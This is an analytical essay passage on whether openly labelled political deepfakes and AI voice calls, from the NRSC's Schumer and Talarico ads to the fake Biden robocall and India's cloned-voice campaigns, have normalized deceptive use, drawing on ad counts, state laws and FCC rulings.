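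Hidden use can thus increase without any change in what people find acceptable, because labels lose votes and few campaigns get caught. Normalization would change this calculation, but not always in the direction critics expect. If open use halved the public's disapproval of both labelled and hidden fakes, a campaign would lose 2 points for a labelled fake and 5 for a hidden one that was caught. The threshold would still be 40 percent, although both kinds of fake would become more attractive relative to an ordinary ad. If people softened only towards labelled fakes, the threshold would fall to 20 percent and more campaigns would choose to label. A campaign already planning to make a fake would have more reason to hide it only if disapproval of hidden fakes fell proportionally more than disapproval of labelled ones.

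## Political ads from 2023 to 2026

In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' national committee started publishing labelled deepfakes of its opponents. During 2026 the number of AI campaign ads in the United States rose steeply, while the share with a label fell. Critics of disclosed use would expect both changes after the committee's example, but it is much harder to show that the example contributed to them, because better software came out at about the same time and researchers were getting better at finding unlabelled ads.

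### A real quotation and an invented grin

In 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted fake images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, a health official whom many Republicans resented for his part in the pandemic response. Dale writes in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that the campaign mixed these with real images and didn't disclose that they were fake. New Hampshire voters received the fake Biden call in January 2024. Even so, researchers at Wesleyan University found that less than $50,000 was spent on AI ads in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Gil (2026) in *$137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Ads Ahead of Midterms*.

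On 17 October 2025, in the third week of a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) released a 30-second video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) describes a realistic AI Schumer who grins and keeps repeating "Every day gets better for us." Schumer did say those words to the news site Punchbowl News, but its article was text only, and the committee added the grin and the repetition. After saying them, he explained that Democrats had prepared for a fight over health care.

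A small transparent watermark in the bottom right corner read "AI GENERATED", and on YouTube the video also had the platform's notice about altered content. Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's communications director, replied to critics that the words were Schumer's own and that the video let voters "see and hear how proud he is of his shutdown". But the committee made up the pride. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, pointed out that the committee could have laid the quotation over a picture of Schumer, as campaigns often do. He also thought the watermark wasn't clear enough for people scrolling through social media. Even viewers who noticed the watermark couldn't tell from it that only the expression was fake.

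The committee drew criticism despite the label, some of it from reporters at conservative publications. Ramsey Touchberry of the Washington Examiner called the video a "slippery slope" even with the disclosure. But the controversy may have helped the committee more than it hurt. Its earlier AI ads had drawn only a few thousand views, while this one had almost 500,000 on X by the same afternoon, according to the news site NOTUS. Rodriguez responded publicly, "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose." She was arguing that people who object to deepfakes will lose, not that deepfakes are right. This is the argument about matching a rival, although her side had moved first.

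NOTUS also noted that OpenAI had released new video models the month before, and that such models could produce realistic footage cheaply. Because the committee's example and the better tools arrived within weeks of each other, either could explain a later rise in campaign deepfakes.

### The same defence for a different ad

In March 2026 the NRSC went further with an ad about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. For more than a minute, a convincing fake Talarico faces the camera and reads out old social media posts that the real Talarico wrote, mostly about race, religion and transgender issues. The fake Talarico also admires the posts, with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". Dale found no evidence that Talarico ever made those remarks.

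A narrator introduces the performance as a "dramatic reading". The words "AI GENERATED" are on screen for almost the entire ad, but are smallest and faintest while the fake Talarico is talking, which is when viewers most need them. Farid, who specialises in digital forensics, said he hadn't noticed them when he first looked at the video.

A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that "These are Talarico's real words", and had no comment on the invented ones. The committee had said much the same about Schumer. His words in the October ad were real, but only some of Talarico's were in March. This is probably the best evidence from these years for the small-steps argument, since the same organisation reused an excuse for a worse case within five months. However, the committee labelled both ads. It made up more in the second, but it didn't move from labelled to unlabelled fakes,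 which is the slide critics predict.

Later ads made up Talarico's words entirely. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes one by Citizens for Sanity, a Trump-aligned group, in which Talarico wears a dress and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Solender reported that in an ad from his opponent, Ken Paxton, Talarico defaces a Bible with crayon and says that God was non-binary. These ads attribute more false words to him than the committee's did, but viewers are much less likely to mistake them for recordings.

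The Bulwark describes the awkward choice that the singing ad left Talarico's campaign. Condemning the ad or threatening to sue would lead more people to see it, but keeping quiet might let it gain ground unanswered. Any norm that depends on public blame has this weakness, because the person with the best reason to complain may do better by saying nothing. Dale says the NRSC similarly sees little downside in deepfakes, because outrage and news coverage bring more attention to the ad's message.

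### Who copied whom

Commenting on the Talarico ad, Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Dale that campaigns seemed to be moving from covert to open use of synthetic media, perhaps because covert use had backfired. She also said that campaigns engage in "competitive boundary-pushing", in which one demonstrates a tactic and others adopt it so as not to fall behind.

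Many ads in the 2026 primaries look like the second. In Kentucky's fourth district, both sides of the Republican primary used AI. One ad showed Representative Thomas Massie checking into a hotel and holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, and another showed his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Trump in a foxhole. In Georgia's Republican primary for governor, Brad Raffensperger's ads showed his opponents fighting each other with pugil sticks, and Burt Jones released an entirely AI-made ad in which a rival shovels money into a furnace.

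The clearest case of copying involved a harmless kind of fake. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, got a lot of attention in the spring from a supporter's AI videos of him as Batman. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, then appeared in a video as a crime-fighting superhero who rescues a cat. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes the Rogers video as part of a superhero bandwagon. If campaigns copy the form of a successful fake this closely, obvious fantasies should mostly lead to more obvious fantasies, and the greater concern is that campaigns will copy realistic fakes with faint labels.

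Low cost can also explain much of the spread. In February the Republican committee of one Virginia county released three AI ads attacking the state's Democratic governor. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* quotes a Republican strategist, Brady Smith, who said the technology was cheap and accessible enough for local groups and minor candidates. A county committee that could never have afforded a film crew could start making such videos without changing its view of what is acceptable.

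Some candidates hid less spectacular uses of AI. Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat who ran in the Texas Senate primary, used it to enlarge the crowd in one of her ads, according to Axios. Dale notes that her campaign wouldn't answer directly when Texas reporters asked about it. Around the same time, Paxton ran an ad that showed Crockett dancing with his Republican rival, John Cornyn, with small print at the end labeling some of the video as satire. Crockett's campaign complained in The Texas Tribune that the ad attacked her for bipartisanship instead of on substance. The enlarged crowd was a smaller fabrication than the dance, but voters were more likely to believe it.

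### What the counts show

Kreps's first observation has less support. Most of the AI ads that researchers found in 2026 had no label, and the labelled share fell with each count. The figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's 28 May release, its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and its October count, which Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

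| Date of count | Ads found | Spending | Share with a label | Share with a label among ads added since the last count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | about 27% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 27% | about 15% |

Based on the percentages, 16 of the 33 ads in May had a label, as did 51 of the 164 in September. Of the 131 ads added between those counts, 35 had a label, or about 27 percent. By October, 59 or 60 ads had a label, depending on how the researchers rounded, so only 8 or 9 of the 56 ads added since September had one, or about 15 percent.

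The number of labelled ads nearly quadrupled between May and October, but the number of unlabelled ads grew more than ninefold, from 17 to about 160. In September, unlabelled ads made up 69 percent of the total but 78 percent of the spending, so sponsors spent roughly 60 percent more per unlabelled ad than per labelled one.

This seems to count against the hope that open use would teach campaigns to label their fakes, although the first fall, from 48 percent to 27 percent, could easily come from the way the researchers searched. In May they followed news reports, watched for deepfakes and searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, a method that finds only labelled ads. The project's student coders, who watch ads and flag likely AI content, had only just begun. By September the list also included ads that the coders had flagged and the team had confirmed, so many more unlabelled ads could be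 included.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 64 AI ads had aired by late May and 16 of them, or 25 percent, were labelled. If the researchers found all 16 but only 17 of the 48 unlabelled ones, they would have listed 33 ads and reported 48 percent as labelled, as they did. If they then found the other 31 over the summer, the September list would include 100 ads that first aired after late May, 35 of them labelled. The true share would have risen from 25 percent of the earlier ads to 35 percent of the later ones, while the published figure fell from 48 to 31 percent. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published counts can't rule it out.

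The second fall, from 27 to 15 percent, came after the coders had started, so the change of method is a weaker explanation for it. But the 15 percent figure is based on only 56 ads. If the ads were independent, a gap this large between the two batches would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. They aren't independent, because one sponsor often makes a whole series. For example, the unlabelled ads showing Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments all came from Senate Leadership Fund, a group aligned with Senate Republicans. If a single sponsor had labelled six more of the 56 ads, the share would have been about a quarter, close to the earlier 27 percent.

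State law also complicates the comparison. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) links the lack of disclosure to differences in state law, so the labelled share depends partly on where sponsors advertise. If the newest ads ran mainly in states that require no label, such as Georgia, the share could have fallen even if no campaign became less willing to disclose.

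The main weakness of the figures is that they combine very different uses of AI. Gil reports that nearly half of the 220 ads contained deepfakes of real politicians, while some campaigns used AI only to save money on stock footage. Few people would call an unlabelled AI picture of a wheat field a misuse. Anywhere from none to somewhat more than half of the deepfakes could have been labelled, depending on how many of the labels were on stock footage instead. The figures therefore don't show how many campaigns used a fake of an opponent without disclosing it, let alone whether the share of such campaigns rose.

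### One party's habit

Democrats mostly did not take up the technique, which suggests that the NRSC's example did not change what the whole industry thought acceptable. Republican sponsors accounted for 70 percent of the ads in May and 81 percent in October, while the Democratic share fell from 18 to 12 percent. Republicans also accounted for 88 percent of the spending in October.

Democrats used AI too, and those shares imply an increase from about 6 ads to about 26. Their candidates and allies have tended to choose milder uses. An ad for Harry Dunn, a congressional candidate in Maryland, included a brief AI shot of men in suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC" throwing golden basketballs at a carnival game. Researchers can easily miss uses like this, so the counts may overstate the gap between the parties.

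Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, thinks Democrats run a greater reputational risk when they use a tool they say the government should regulate. According to Gil, one of Talarico's ads ended with the words "Made by humans. Not AI". His campaign must think some voters still dislike AI ads.

This counts against general normalization, but not against normalization among Republicans, who are most likely to respect a Republican committee. But Republican consultants were also quicker to adopt AI for other work. Greenwood reports that in a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, more Republicans than Democrats used AI every day. Of all the professionals surveyed, 83 percent used it for work at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Someone who already drafts scripts and fundraising emails with AI needs less encouragement to try it for video, whatever the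 NRSC does.

Voters don't seem to have become much more accepting of deceptive AI. In a survey that the association's foundation released in October 2026, 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something he never said. Opposition this high leaves little room for a measurable increase, though a substantial decline would have shown up. Without an earlier survey that used the same question, we can't establish a trend, but the figure is still striking after a year in which campaigns made and widely broadcast many such videos.

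The survey question also doesn't rule out the NRSC's preferred defence, since Schumer did say the words in the October video. In the same survey, 84 percent thought it unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate, so voters apparently object even to the friendlier uses that many campaigns hope they will accept. Julie Sweet, who handles advocacy for the association, summed up the message as "Don't use AI to deceive me or dupe me or other people".

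### Laws that permit by regulating

Most state legislatures have moved to restrict deepfakes in political ads. Solender counts four states that prohibit certain deepfakes and 27 more that require some form of disclosure. Oregon's disclosure law passed in 2024 with broad majorities of both parties. Legislators would have had little reason to pass such laws if they had come to see deepfakes as ordinary campaigning, although many voted before the wave of 2026.

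The laws differ in what they forbid and who can enforce them. Since 2019, Texas law has allowed up to a year in jail for a deepfake video made to deceive voters and influence an election. But it covers only the last 30 days before the vote, so it did not apply to the NRSC's Talarico ad in March. Colorado and Washington require a label in the file's metadata as well as one that people can see or hear. In Montana and Virginia, a candidate can sue over an unauthorised imitation much as a company would sue over its trademark. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, most states let the imitated candidate sue whoever paid for the ad, while California lets anyone sue to have it taken down, and in Maryland only the state can act.

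Disclosure laws are ambiguous evidence about norms, however. A legislature that requires a label on a deepfake of an opponent also makes clear that the deepfake is legal once labeled. The NRSC's unnamed source said the Talarico ad was "within all legal and ethical parameters", without distinguishing the two. Critics of open use could fairly say that these laws have helped shift campaigns from asking whether to make a deepfake to asking how small its label can be. Legislators would reply that courts might well strike down anything stricter. Courts have already struck down deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws didn't exempt satire, which the First Amendment protects.

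Campaigns have begun to argue over the satire exemption. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, posted at least 22 AI ads on social media between April and mid-October. In August the state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections that his campaign had broken the law on disclosing deceptive AI content. His campaign replied that satirical ads don't need a disclosure.

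Oregon officials were facing a similar argument from Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary there in May. One of his unlabelled videos showed Governor Tina Kotek and Representative Janelle Bynum tormenting terrified children in a Satanic ritual, with glowing eyes, claws and a bleeding goat statue. It had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by July. Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate in another district, asked the state to investigate. Lockwood could be fined up to $10,000 if the state takes him to court and wins.

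Oregon's law requires a label only on a depiction that "a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual" and that shows something that didn't happen. Lockwood was preparing to argue that nobody could believe his videos, and he noted that the law exempts satire and parody. He is probably right that nobody could believe the video with the goat. VanderHart found commenters under both main videos pointing out that they were AI-made. If the state lost, campaigns would learn that an outrageous enough fake needs no label, which might not do much harm. Ads like Blakeman's, which put Kathy Hochul at an upscale dinner, are harder to judge because the scene is meant as satire but could easily have happened.

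Lockwood and Blakeman's campaign claimed that their videos were satire, rather than arguing that deceiving voters is acceptable. The NRSC similarly claimed that it was quoting its opponents and had labelled its work. People choose excuses that they expect others to accept, so these excuses suggest that the rule against deception still had authority in 2026, even among campaigns that were testing its limits. A better sign of normalization would be a campaign that admitted trying to fool voters and saw no need to apologise.

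### After the election

Spending on AI ads reached $187 million by the end of the midterms, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). If the $187 million is comparable with Wesleyan's total, sponsors spent about $50 million of it in just over the last three weeks.

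AI ads don't seem to have helped Republicans much. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his race, and Republicans lost up and down the ballot. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) notes that Steve Hilton, who appeared as a gladiator in one of his own AI ads, failed to become governor of California. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try.

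Defeat is poor evidence that the ads failed. The party that bought nine tenths of the AI ads also had a bad year for other reasons, so the results don't show whether the ads hurt it, and some of its candidates might have lost by more without AI. The strategists' reaction is more relevant. If they thought voters had punished them for deepfakes, they would presumably be talking about holding back. Their talk of experimenting suggests that they think they need better technique, so a disappointing election alone seems unlikely to restrain campaigns in 2028.

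### What would settle it

Researchers could remove much of the uncertainty by reviewing ads that have already aired. They could take a random sample of political ads from 2025 and 2026, crop out any labels, and ask coders which ads contain AI. Labelled ads would then be no easier to find than the rest. Sorting the results by the date each ad first aired, not the date somebody listed it, would show whether the labelled share really fell. Software could catch some of what people miss. PolitiFact reported that when the governor of Texas posted a picture of a female Talarico in June, Google's Gemini found that Google's AI had edited or generated most or all of it. That check didn't depend on a label, although it presumably works only for pictures made with Google's tools.

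Coders would also need to record whether an ad shows a realistic fake of a real person, how large any label is and how long it stays on screen, and whether the state required one on that date. The critics' claim is about realistic deepfakes with no label or one that nobody could be expected to notice, which are a fairly small part of the total. The overall figures don't show whether the number of these ads rose sharply or stayed flat.

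Even if hidden deepfakes clearly increased, researchers would still need to find out why. Campaign finance records could help, because they often name the consultants and firms a campaign paid, and the same firms work in many races. Researchers could compare Republican firms that had a labelled deepfake in one of their races early on with similar Republican firms that didn't. Both groups could buy the same software, and both work for the party that uses AI more. If hidden deepfakes then increased faster among the firms that had worked in a race with a labelled one, that would be evidence for the critics, though researchers would still have to check that those firms weren't working in closer and nastier races.

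Researchers would also need to track the firms' own views, since a firm can copy a tactic it still thinks is wrong. They could ask consultants now, and again before the 2028 election, whether it is ethical to run a realistic deepfake of an opponent without a label, and how many of their competitors they think do it. If approval of unlabelled deepfakes rose most among consultants who had worked near labelled ones, disclosed use would have made misuse more acceptable to the people best placed to commit it. If only their estimates of how many competitors do it rose, they would be copying a practice they still disapproved of, and a regulator might be able to stop it by enforcing the rules against everyone at once.

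## AI voices in phone calls

A phone call can't show a watermark, so listeners learn that a voice is artificial only if the caller tells them or the voice sounds wrong. Calls also leave less of a public record than ads, and nobody has a full list of the AI calls that voters have received. But reporters closely covered the few early public examples. Only a handful of well-known AI calls could have served as the model for the fake Joe Biden call that New Hampshire voters received in January 2024, so it is possible to check whether they did.

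### A hair appointment, a mayor and a volunteer

On 8 May 2018 Google previewed Duplex, a service that lets its voice assistant book appointments by phone. Bloomberg News' *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018) describes the assistant talking to a hair salon receptionist with human-sounding "ums" and "hmms", and to a restaurant employee about a table. According to Fortune (2018), the people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to software. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci was horrified that the audience had cheered. Digital Journal reproduced a post in which another critic, Ka-Ping Yee, wrote that Google had "presented, celebrated, and normalized" deceiving people for private gain.

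Yee was worried about normalization, but from an undisclosed use of AI rather than a disclosed one. Critics won a concession two days after the demonstration, when Google said it was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in", though it didn't tell BuzzFeed News how that would work (*Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*). In November, The Verge (2018) reported that Google still promised to make clear when an AI was calling. The article argued for fuller announcements but acknowledged that people might hang up on them, which is a more immediate risk than the goodwill a campaign may lose by labeling a video.

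Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, told reporters in October 2023 that the city was using AI to make calls in his voice in languages he doesn't speak. Thousands of the calls were in Spanish, over 250 in Yiddish, over 160 in Mandarin, and 112 in Cantonese or Haitian Creole, according to figures from the news site The City (cited in Calma, 2023). The calls promoted city hiring events and, according to the Associated Press (2023), didn't disclose that AI had generated them or that Adams speaks only English. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a group that campaigns against surveillance, said "The mayor is making deepfakes of himself", which is also the title of the Governing article that quotes him.

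Adams had agreed to the use of his own voice, and he told the press what he was doing. But someone who picked up the phone and heard the mayor speaking Yiddish had no way of knowing the voice was AI-generated unless she had read about it. The deception was minor, since the job fairs were real, but it gave voters a false impression of what the mayor had in common with them.

Two months later, the campaign of Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, was much more open. PoliticsPA reported that its calls began, "Hello. My name is Ashley, and I'm an artificial intelligence volunteer". Ashley could hold a conversation about Daniels's policies and her opponent, Representative Scott Perry, in a slightly metallic voice meant to remind people that they were talking to an AI. Inquirer's *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI political campaign caller* reports that Civox, which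 made Ashley, chose both the voice and the disclosure, though the law required neither. Ashley didn't imitate anybody, so nobody else's consent was needed.

The campaign wanted to "lead by example". VICE was more sceptical, writing that the bot was disclosing what it was "for now". By then Ashley had called thousands of people, and one of Civox's founders, Ilya Mouzykantskii, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that the company had "far more demand than we have supply". He said its calls cost much less than paid human callers but more than simple robocalls. As a founder, he had good reason to talk up demand, but if he was right, other campaigns wanted the service before anyone knew whether it won votes. They seem to have been more interested in cheap labour than in following Daniels's example.

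### The call in Biden's voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a voice like Biden's. Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the call used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and urged people to "save" their votes for November. The caller ID falsely pointed to a prominent New Hampshire Democrat, according to the League of Women Voters. Biden hadn't agreed to the call, and it didn't disclose that the voice was fake.

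Steven Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted organising the fake Biden robocalls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, fined him $6 million in September 2024. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that a jury acquitted him of all the criminal charges in June 2025. The jurors had to decide whether the calls met the legal definitions of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, so they could have acquitted him and still found the calls unacceptable.

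Kramer and three companies that helped distribute the call also faced a civil lawsuit. The companies settled, and two of them acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". The League of Women Voters reported that a court order then ended the case against Kramer. A consultant considering a similar call would have seen that Kramer was acquitted but also fined.

### Was Kramer following an example?

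The claim about open use holds here only if a respected actor's disclosed use came first and made Kramer more willing to deceive voters. The dates alone rule out much of this.

| When it became public | Call | Did it tell listeners about the AI? | Whose consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Google Duplex demonstration | No, but Google then promised to | No particular person imitated |
| October 2023 | Eric Adams's calls | No | His own |
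| December 2023 | "Ashley" | Yes | No particular person imitated |
| January 2024 | Fake Biden call | No | None |
| February 2024 | The Shotline | Yes | Parents of the dead |

Only Ashley was both disclosed to listeners from the start and used before the Biden call, by about six weeks. It was also the least like Kramer's call, because it had a robotic voice and didn't pretend to be a real person. If disclosed uses tend to encourage undisclosed uses of the same kind, Ashley should have led to undisclosed chatbots rather than an imitation of Biden.

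Adams's calls resemble Kramer's much more closely, since they also used a well-known politician's cloned voice in a robocall. Kramer may have read about them. But Adams hadn't told listeners that the voice was cloned, so even if his calls did inspire Kramer, they would show hidden cloning with the speaker's consent encouraging hidden cloning without it. Critics could reasonably reply that Adams himself told the public about the calls, and that a mayor speaking openly about a technique does more to make it respectable than a disclosure in the recording would. Supporting that reply would require evidence that Kramer knew of the calls and was reassured by them.

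Kramer's stated motive suggests that he got the idea from warnings about deepfakes in politics rather than from the respectable uses of AI voices. He said he wanted to send a wake-up call about the dangers of AI, according to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026). If so, he was relying on people to be shocked, and he would have had little reason to expect that if he thought AI calls had become respectable.

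He may not have been telling the truth, since claiming a public-spirited motive could help a man facing a fine and a trial. The false caller ID made the call more believable, which would have helped either a stunt or a real attempt to keep people at home. But AI calls aren't needed to explain an attempt to keep people at home either. Swenson describes robocalls from 2020 that falsely told tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could expose them to arrest and debt collection. The men behind those calls, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, were fined about $5.1 million.

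PoliticsPA mentions that a group supporting Ron DeSantis had also used AI to imitate the voice of his rival Donald Trump in July 2023, three months before Adams spoke to reporters about his own calls. Kramer's call therefore combined two things that other operatives had already done dishonestly, and the audio reportedly cost only a dollar. None of this proves that Kramer was indifferent to what others had done, but on the available evidence, respectable uses of AI voices explain very little about his call.

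### A disclosed voice after the scandal

On 14 February 2024, six years after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the gun control groups March For Our Lives and Change the Ref launched The Shotline, a website from which anyone could send AI-generated messages to members of Congress. This was too late to have influenced Kramer. According to Michigan Public's *Gun violence killed them. Now, their voices will lobby Congress* (2024), each of the six messages was meant to sound like someone killed with a gun. One used the voice of Joaquin Oliver, who died at Parkland and whose parents founded Change the Ref. It told whoever answered that "my parents used AI to recreate my voice to call you".

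Joaquin couldn't agree to having his voice recreated, so his parents decided for him. The website also had a form for other families to submit the voices of people they had lost. In the release from March For Our Lives, Joaquin's father, Manuel Oliver, acknowledged that some people might judge him for recreating his murdered son's voice, and said they should instead judge politicians who did nothing. In KSL's *These 6 young people died by gun violence*, he explained that he and his wife had spent six years trying almost everything else to get people's attention.

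Disclosing the use of AI is a disadvantage for most campaigns, but here it was a large part of the message. The call is powerful because the listener knows that Joaquin is dead and that his parents had to use AI to recreate his voice. If the caller had hidden the AI, the call would have made no sense. This sort of use gives others no incentive to omit the disclosure, and it teaches people who admire it nothing about how to deceive anyone.

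The groups went ahead less than a month after the Biden call, so the scandal evidently hadn't made all cloned voices unusable for a cause with a reputation to protect. The campaign was still going in August, when the Olivers were touring the country in a school bus and playing Joaquin's message at rallies, according to GBH's report from Boston, *AI-assisted campaign against gun violence that uses voices of deceased rallies* (2024). Some people may have become more comfortable with AI voices after hearing the message. But nobody asked listeners about The Shotline and the Biden call before and after they heard it, so we can't tell whether sympathy for one reduced disapproval of the other.

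### A rule about unwanted calls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the Biden call, the FCC ruled unanimously that these words cover current AI systems that generate human voices.

A caller who uses an AI voice to call a mobile phone needs the prior express consent of the person called, unless there is an emergency or the FCC has made an exemption. For telemarketing, the consent must be in writing. Inside Global Tech's *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024) adds that a caller can't avoid the rule by having a live person operate the voice. But since 1992 the FCC has allowed noncommercial calls with artificial or prerecorded voices to home landlines without consent, within certain limits.

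Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC rules voice cloned robocalls are covered by the TCPA* (2024) points out that callers with consent can still use an AI voice, so the ruling did not ban AI robocalls, although some reports said it did. The consent required is that of the person called, not of the person imitated. Even if Biden had approved every word of a message in his cloned voice, his campaign would still have needed permission from each voter before playing it to a mobile phone.

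According to Steptoe's *FCC bans robocalls using AI-generated voices*, the FCC worried that a cloned voice could deceive people into thinking that a relative or someone else they trust is calling. But the law it applied protects people from unwanted calls, including honest ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) notes that the law covers informational calls as well as sales calls. A call to a mobile phone about a city job fair therefore needs consent, and so does a call from Ashley, even if it introduces itself clearly.

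The Biden call prompted a ruling that confirmed limits on honest AI calls as well as deceptive ones, which is nearly the reverse of what critics predicted. But the ruling offers little support to defenders of open use, because it treats disclosed and undisclosed calls the same. It doesn't require a campaign that has consent to disclose the AI voice, and disclosure doesn't remove the need for consent.

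In August 2024 the FCC proposed to fill part of that gap by defining AI-generated calls and requiring callers to disclose them (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*, 2024). To protect helpful uses, it also proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make calls that aren't telemarketing, according to the National Law Review. Without the exemption, someone who can't speak could need consent before phoning a stranger's mobile. Consumer groups supported requiring disclosure for some AI calls but thought it unwarranted for many others, according to comments published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

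More than two years later, the FCC doesn't appear to have adopted the disclosure rule. Its October 2026 changes to its call rules deal mainly with opt-outs and fraud alerts from banks, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. A bill before Congress would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*.

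### Asking for an exemption

On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use prerecorded or AI voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions, which are largely the same as those for landlines: no more than three calls to a line in 30 days, an automated way to opt out and a do-not-call list. None requires the caller to say that the voice is artificial.

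The group said it wanted to reach voters in more languages, much as Adams was doing, and Swenson reports that it also hoped to make polls more accurate. Critics of open use might see the chain here, with a sympathetic purpose supporting a looser rule that also benefits dishonest callers. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Swenson that the exemption could weaken a major deterrent for bad actors, although other laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply. Rouzer (2026) warned in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* of deepfakes imitating voices that people recognise.

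But the petition doesn't depend on greater tolerance of AI voices. Its precedents are the landline exemption, which is decades older than voice cloning, and exemptions for calls to mobile phones about matters such as package deliveries. The group could have made most of the same argument for an ordinary recording of a candidate.

The petition is more useful as evidence that the law was holding callers back. The Club for Growth complained that the current rules "chill important political speech". In the same election cycle, political groups spent $187 million on AI ads, which federal law largely did not regulate. If disapproval were the main restraint on AI in campaigns, it should have restrained the ads too. This comparison is only suggestive without a count of AI calls, and the Club for Growth had an obvious interest in calling the rules a burden. The petition was still pending on 20 October.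 At the end of that month, EPIC was urging the FCC to reject it entirely, arguing that an unwanted call is no less intrusive when it is political.

### India's authorised clones

India's 2024 election gives some idea of what political calling looks like without such a rule. Politicians there had their own voices cloned to reach speakers of the country's 22 official languages. *AI's positive role during Indian polls* (Shukla and Schneier, 2024) estimates that parties spent $50 million on authorised AI content. One of India's largest business messaging companies told WIRED that callers made more than 50 million AI voice clone calls in the two months before voting began in April. That figure comes from the industry that sold the calls, so it may be too high, but even a tenth of it would be far more than all the American calls described here.

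Much of the appeal of AI calls is their low price. According to the Harvard Political Review, a politician could send personalised calls or videos to 10 million people for about $60,000, or about 0.6 cents each. Reaching them with a rally would have cost ten times as much.

The politicians had agreed to the use of their voices, but it is much less clear what the listeners knew. In the WIRED article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the deepfake maker Divyendra Singh Jadoun prepares a clone of a politician named Rathore to address voters by name, discuss the issues that matter to them and answer questions. The article suggests that some voters might not realise they were talking to a machine. In Outlook's *The Rise of AI Deception in Elections*, Jadoun said that all he could do was play a message at the start saying that the call was AI-generated. Outlook doubted that this would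 help rural voters who had never heard of generative AI.

If open use encourages dishonest use, the effect should be visible in India. Jadoun told Sky News that 45 to 50 percent of the requests he had received since October or November 2023 were for unethical deepfakes, and he told The Secretariat's *In Elections 2024, Don't Believe Everything You See* that asking for a clone of an opposition leader seemed to be "common practice". He said he refused these requests, but others were apparently less strict. During a sting by the magazine India Today, the founder of one consultancy offered to make damaging deepfakes of opposition candidates.

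The dates give the critics little support, because by Jadoun's account the dishonest requests began months before the great wave of authorised calls, so the wave can't have caused the early ones. His earlier, open work may have contributed, since dishonest customers could easily find a man who calls himself "the Indian Deepfaker". But he told BOOM, in *Deepfakes underwhelm as political parties rely on cheap AI voice clones*, that parties weren't going to companies for unethical work because the tools had become accessible enough for them to do it themselves. That is hard to reconcile with half his requests being unethical, unless he meant that most of the demand never reached firms like his. In that case, neither his refusals nor his example would have made much difference to the total amount of unethical work.

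Shukla and Schneier concluded that Indian campaigns mostly used AI constructively, and Daepp and colleagues found few serious fakes meant to damage an opponent. These findings are at least mildly encouraging for defenders of open use, since they came after tens of millions of authorised calls. But researchers would be most likely to miss misuse in phone calls, because a fake call to a few thousand villagers may never reach a fact-checker, while a deepfake video on social media can reach one within hours.

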